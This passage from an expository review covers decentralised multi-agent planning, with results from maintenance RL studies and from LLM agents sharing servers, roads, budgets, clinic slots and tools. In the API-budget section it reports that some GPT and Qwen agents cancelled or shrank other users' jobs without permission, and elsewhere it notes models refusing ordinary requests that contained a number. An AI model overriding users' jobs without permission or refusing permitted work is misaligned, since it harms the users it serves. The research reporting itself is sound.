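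The detailed results of Bhustali and colleagues show that a good part of the loss comes from failed learning, not just from missing information. DCMAC lost 6.8 per cent when one component was enough. None of that loss came from missing information, because its actors had all the controller's information and could in principle have followed the controller's plan. Results also varied widely between runs of the same method with the same information. The best of ten runs of an independent actor-critic method had a cost of 57.90, while two had costs over 222.

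IACC found separate policies that come within 6.3 per cent of the solver's plan, so missing information can account for at most 6.3 percentage points of the loss relative to that plan. VDN lost 15.4 per cent, so at least nine points of its loss come from failed learning. The loss from missing information may be well below 6.3 per cent. In IACC's best policies, two agents repair their components every five steps, at staggered times, and the other two do nothing. No agent ever inspects anything, and agents that also made good use of inspections might do better. Measuring the loss from missing information exactly would require the optimal separate policies, which the paper does not compute.

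The solver's plan may not be optimal either, because the solver stopped after 48 hours, before its bounds met. For the system that needs one component, the plan has a cost of 50.41 and the approximate lower bound is 43.67. If a lower-cost central plan exists, all the losses are larger than the table shows.

### When independent learners do well

Agents that ignore one another while learning did better in other experiments. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) compared independent methods with centrally trained ones in four small games. In a cooperative version of Space Invaders where both players see everything, independent Q-learning with a neural network did better than several centrally trained methods, though a central-critic method called MAPPO did better still. The players' ships can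 pass through each other, so each player can do well by shooting as many aliens as possible.

In a second game, each of two agents has to reach a target that only the other agent knows, so they must communicate. Independent Q-learning without memory did worse than the centrally trained methods, but with memory it matched them. In a chase with three predators and one prey, independent learners became good individually but failed to learn to cooperate.

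The more recent 2026 maintenance study compares MAPPO and IPPO, which update their policies in the same way but differ in that MAPPO trains with a central critic and IPPO with separate ones. These are their losses relative to the solver's plan.

| Components the system needs | IPPO, separate critics | MAPPO, central critic |
|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.3% | 6.8% |
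| 1 of 4 | 8.6% | 7.4% |

Neither is consistently better, which fits the argument that both kinds of critic change a policy in the same direction on average. IPPO also outperformed VDN and QMIX when one component was enough.

These findings are compatible with a large loss from decentralisation because Lee and colleagues compare learning methods with each other. IPPO does well by that standard in all four systems, but IPPO and MAPPO both do over 7 per cent worse than a nearly optimal plan when one component is enough. Independent learners come close to the optimum when each agent's best action hardly depends on what the others are doing at that moment, as in the system that needs every component.

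Amato notes that "independent" methods usually assume that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes, and that they may perform poorly otherwise. The versions of IPPO with the most impressive results, including the one in the maintenance study, also train a single network that all the agents share. Robots with different owners, each learning on its own schedule, would have neither synchronised training nor a shared network.

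## Language-model agents that share limited resources

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a written description of the agent's situation and carries out the action the model chooses. The description serves as the agent's local history, and the model as its policy. Two agents that run the same model on the same text therefore have the same policy, even when the task requires them to act differently.

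Researchers tested such agents in five studies in 2026. Two of the studies use Dec-POMDPs, in which the whole team shares one reward. In *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026), agents have to find tools that belong to other agents. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), two agents have to cooperate without having agreed on a plan.

The other three studies use games in which each agent has its own goal, although the researchers also measure how well the group does. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent's goal is to get its own job processed. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), it is a short drive. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026),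 each agent serves a different user.

A group may do badly because its agents cannot see information they need, reason alike when they should act differently, fail to act on what they know, or have separate goals. To find the cause, an experiment has to change one of these factors and keep the others fixed.

### A server that has recovered

In the server study, 16 agents each have one job and four rounds to get it processed. In each round, an agent can send its job to server A, send it to server B or wait. B can process two jobs per round. A is down for the first two rounds and can then process six per round. If a server receives too many jobs, the ones it accepts are chosen by lottery. All agents see the same report of the servers' capacities, but it is two rounds old, so it still lists A at zero after A has recovered.

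An agent that knows A may recover can infer that the old report may be out of date. To test whether agents make this inference, Ezaki and colleagues sent every job to B for the first two rounds and then let the 12 agents with unfinished jobs choose. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions when they had no description of how A might recover.

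A 69-word description of the possible recovery changed this, but only with a detailed report giving a separate observation time for each server. Luna then chose A 58 per cent of the time and Haiku 99 per cent. With a compact report of the same capacities instead, both chose A about 1 per cent of the time. The agents had essentially the same information in both cases, so the poor result with the compact report came from how the models used that information.

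Haiku's agents were better at noticing that A might be available, but they completed only 6.1 jobs on average that round, compared with 7.5 for Luna's. Almost all of Haiku's agents went to A and left B idle.

### Nine jobs and room for eight

For the final round, the researchers again fixed the earlier events. Nine jobs remain, and one agent has already succeeded at A. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of completed jobs is

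$$C(m,b) = \min(m, 6) + \min(b, 2).$$

Sending seven jobs to A and two to B completes eight. If all nine go to A, the servers complete only six. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could raise its chance of success from 6/9 to 1 by switching to B.

Yet once the agents saw a record of the success at A, they usually all chose A. In 24 groups per model, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol chose A every time, and Luna did so in 215 of 216 decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 chose A 212 times and refused to answer the other four times. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending 147 of 216 jobs to the smaller server, and completed an average of 4.88 jobs per group.

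The nine agents received identical text, so each had the same probability $p$ of choosing A, and none could see the others' choices. Such agents can average at most 7.40 jobs, with $p$ at about 0.74, because chance sometimes sends too many of them to one server.

| How the nine agents choose | Average number of completed jobs |
|---|---|
| Seven always choose A and two always choose B | 8 |
| Each chooses A with probability 0.74, the best value for the group | 7.40 |
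| Each chooses A with probability 0.81, an equilibrium for selfish agents | 7.29 |
| All choose A | 6 |

Selfishness needs to cause only a little of the loss in the table. Agents with identical policies lose at least 0.60 jobs because they cannot take fixed, different roles. Separate goals add another 0.11 jobs to the loss in equilibrium, and the remaining 1.29 comes from all the agents choosing A. A Dec-POMDP planner could avoid the entire loss by giving the agents different policies, just as it can reserve the charging slot for one robot.

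The equilibrium calculation assumes that the agents know nine jobs remain, which they had not been told. But adding this number to the prompt did not solve the problem. Haiku still always chose A, and Luna chose it more often with one report layout and less often with the other.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, their numbers differed. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall, grouped differently.

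| Model | Jobs completed without a number | With the same number | With different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 jobs to A when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 when their numbers differed. Its agents were about as likely to choose A in both conditions, but they spread out within a group only when their numbers differed, so how often individual agents choose A does not determine how a group divides its jobs. This comparison isolates the effect of identical inputs better than any other in the five studies, because the agents' goals, models and knowledge of the servers stay the same.

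In a separate test, Sol always chose A if its number was below 0.7 and otherwise chose B two thirds of the time, so a group with one shared number tends to make the same choice. Haiku ignored the numbers, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku agents did split between A and B when an explicit rule told those with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the others to choose A. They then completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above the long-run ceiling of 7.40 because of the particular numbers drawn.

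Crowding does no harm if the server can serve everyone before the deadline. When only six jobs remained, or when the nine agents had two rounds left, the Haiku agents still all chose A and completed every job.

### A warning that keeps drivers off the empty road

The traffic study has no hidden capacity. Every day, 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads. If $n$ of $N$ drivers take a road, the trip takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, which is the lowest possible average. The even split is also an equilibrium, so separate goals do not have to make the average trip longer.

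Each agent saw which road it had taken and its travel time for the last five days, along with a message sent to all drivers. When the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see this information and switch to that road. About 96 per cent of the agents took the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

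With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes but would need 26.4 if no one else switched roads. Few drivers switched, and the pattern lasted for all 100 days of the longest runs. The agents often explained staying by saying that other drivers would switch. They resemble the level-1 robots in the charger example, each of which leaves the slot free for a partner that is doing the same.

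Telling the agents the previous day's travel times as well as the warning lowered the average only to 86 minutes. Warning fewer of them worked better. Agents who saw only travel times took the previously less crowded road about 70 per cent of the time, and agents who saw the tip and the warning took it about 4 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent receive the warning, the expected share on that road is

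$$0.7 \cdot 0.70 + 0.3 \cdot 0.04 \approx 0.50.$$

In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned and 95 with everyone warned.

The warning had a much weaker effect on some other models, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced its average with the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But GPT-6 Luna, with its default amount of reasoning, averaged 92 minutes even without the warning, so more reasoning does not reliably prevent agents from crowding one road.

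People did much better. In 12 groups of 20, they averaged 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning, about what choosing by coin toss would give. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, and these differences may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

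### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara and colleagues compared ways of serving several users in 77 scenarios across four environments. A coordinator is one agent that receives every user's requests. In a communicating team, each user has their own agent and the agents can send each other messages. A silent team also has one agent per user, but the agents can't message each other. In theory, the coordinator's best policy is at least as good for the group as either team's best joint policy, as with the controller in a joint MDP.

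In the API-budget environment, four to 16 researchers need to run jobs overnight that use a language model, but their shared budget for the model's output is too small to finish them all. The score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would achieve.

| Model | Coordinator | Communicating team | Silent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
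| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The theory predicts this order for optimal policies, but missing information cannot explain all of these losses. The Opus 5 coordinator received every request and still lost 36 per cent of the value. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that did fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Each agent also served one user, whereas the score covered all users' jobs.

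Adding a team leader with no jobs of its own improved the score at every team size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, the team even beat the coordinator with four or eight users. But the leader gave the teams both a group objective and a decision-maker, so this result does not show which of the two they had lacked.

A high score can also hide conflict. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

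In the merge-queue environment, four users want to add corrected code to a shared project before a deadline, but there are too few machines to test all of it in time. Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 92 per cent. Teams rarely prioritised the most valuable changes. Once all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5 teams reached about 97 per cent without a leader.

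### Missing facts and missed appointments

The clinic environment comes closer to separating missing information from poor follow-through. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent must move a routine appointment to make room for each one. A case succeeds if the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. In half the scenarios, one call contains all the facts that make the case urgent. In the other half, the facts are spread over two to five calls, which may reach different agents in a team.

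The table shows how many percentage points communicating teams scored below the coordinator.

| Model | Facts scattered over several calls | All facts in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The coordinator also has to piece together the scattered facts, so comparing the two columns shows roughly how much splitting the facts between agents lowers performance. The split accounts for most of the gap for both GPT models and Sonnet 5. For Opus 5 and Qwen3.8 Max, the gap is about as large when every agent gets the facts in one call, so it must have another cause.

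Records from the Opus 5 teams show that, when they failed to book a patient with scattered facts in time, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases. The agent acting for the patient had them by its last action in 57 per cent. Opus 5's agents often booked such patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

Better instructions removed most of these failures. The new instructions required agents to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, to act on facts learned from other callers and to finish booking before ending the call. Across all 24 clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. Sonnet 5 teams improved from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent, compared with 74.2 per cent for the coordinator.

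The agents still had separate conversations and no new facts about the patients, so missing information alone cannot explain their earlier results. The coordinators were run without the new instructions, but they could have followed the same procedure. The comparison therefore shows that the original coordinators scored well below the best result they could have achieved, not that separate agents are better.

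Direct messaging made some teams perform worse. On the cases attempted by teams both with and without it, Opus 5 scored 81.0 per cent without direct messaging and 69.5 per cent with it. Optional messages cannot lower the value of the best joint policy, because agents can ignore them, so the agents must have made poorer decisions when they could send messages. Teams without direct messaging could still share some information through the patients' notes and the calendar.

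In the fourth environment, personal assistants arrange group orders and bookings, and the timing of messages matters. One user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed team runs, somebody had sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent had it entered that agent's conversation before the agent placed the order. The agent usually honoured the request if it had received it by then and usually did not otherwise.

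To test whether late messages caused the failures, Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs but prevented agents from ordering until they had read all their messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 per cent of these runs, compared with 46 per cent when the runs were repeated without this change. This suggests that some of the failures occurred because agents ordered before reading information they had already been sent.

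### Finding tools through neighbours

In DecArena, each tool belongs to one agent, and agents can contact only their neighbours in a network. One agent receives a task, such as passing a piece of text through two tools and combining the results with a third. No agent has a list of the tools' owners, so requests may have to pass through several agents. Because a secret key determines each tool's output, an agent cannot guess the answer and has to find the tool's owner.

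Cheng and colleagues used networks of 10 to 1,000 agents, with connections that were random, concentrated on a few hubs, or more common between agents with similar tools. Every agent had a path to every tool it needed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with two of the language models they tested.

| What the agents know or do | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Act on their own view of the network | 6.4 | 5.2 |
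| Also receive instructions to collaborate | not reported | 7.8 |
| First agent knows the routes to all the tools | 33.5 | not reported |
| All agents know these routes | 27.7 | not reported |
| Forward every request to all neighbours | 71.3 | 40.6 |
| Use GraphHarness | 30.6 | 53.7 |

Telling the agents to collaborate hardly helped, so unwillingness was probably not the main problem. Knowing the routes helped much more. Cheng and colleagues' full results list three models for this test, all with success rates between 33.3 and 33.6 per cent.

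Forwarding every request to all neighbours requires no knowledge of where the tools are, so the agents could have done it from the start. It raised success by 65 percentage points for Gemma and 35 for Qwen. At least that much of their original failure therefore came from a poor policy for using the local information they had. Forwarding to all neighbours also sends many unnecessary messages, which the success rate does not measure.

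The agents still follow through poorly when they know the routes. They completed fewer tasks when every agent had the routes than when only the first one did, although the others could have ignored the routes.

GraphHarness, the paper's own method, lets neighbours exchange summaries of useful routes before the test, and each round of exchanges spreads the information further. During the test, agents also remember which neighbours helped with earlier requests. With Qwen, the method worked better than forwarding everything, but with Gemma it worked much worse. It depends on agents forwarding requests in good faith. A single agent that deliberately chose the least promising neighbour lowered Qwen's success rate from 53.7 to 22.5 per cent.

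Cheng and colleagues do not report a success rate for a central agent with a complete list of tools, so their experiments show what helps separate agents but do not measure how much the team loses by being decentralised.

### Partners without an agreed plan

Agents from different developers may have no joint plan, even if they share the same reward. Researchers call cooperation between such agents zero-shot coordination.

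In one of the games that Hayler and colleagues used, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob without reducing the reward by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal but reduces the reward by 5. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

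Players who have agreed whether "on" means cat or dog always earn 10. Without an agreement, neither meaning is more natural, and two players who each pick one at random average 0, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall for a guaranteed total of 5.

The researchers asked five language models to write programs that could play both roles. They then paired programs from different runs and different models. In a second test, they also gave every model the same written principle, which was to avoid arbitrary conventions, meaning those that an equivalent convention could replace.

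| Alice's and Bob's programs | Average reward without the principle | With the principle |
|---|---|---|
| The same program plays both roles | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs from the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs from different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

The game, the hidden animal and the possible signals are the same in every row, so the low scores in the last two rows come from incompatible policies. With the principle, the failure rate in games between different models fell from 51 to 1 per cent.

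In this game, reasoning alike can help because both players need to give the signal the same meaning. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat and cooperated well with itself. But copies of the same model may not settle on the same convention. When playing Alice, GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw.

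More capable models did not reliably make the safer choice. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in none of its games with low reasoning effort and in 74 per cent with high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did so in more than 11 per cent. Hayler and colleagues note that their experiments cannot distinguish poor reasoning about a partner from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

Another of their games is closer to sharing a charging slot. Two agents have to pass through a tunnel in opposite directions, and its narrowest part has room for only one. Each turn reduces the reward by 1. When one program controlled both agents, four of the five models scored about −5. Pairs of programs from different models averaged −21.8, because they often failed to settle who should go first. The written principle raised the average only to −16.0. Avoiding arbitrary roles helps little when one agent has to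 go first and the choice of which one is arbitrary.

The principle can also stop agents from developing a useful convention. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, agents can learn from earlier rounds what a signal means. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast earned 95.8 in total without the principle, but with it they took the safe option every time and earned 50.
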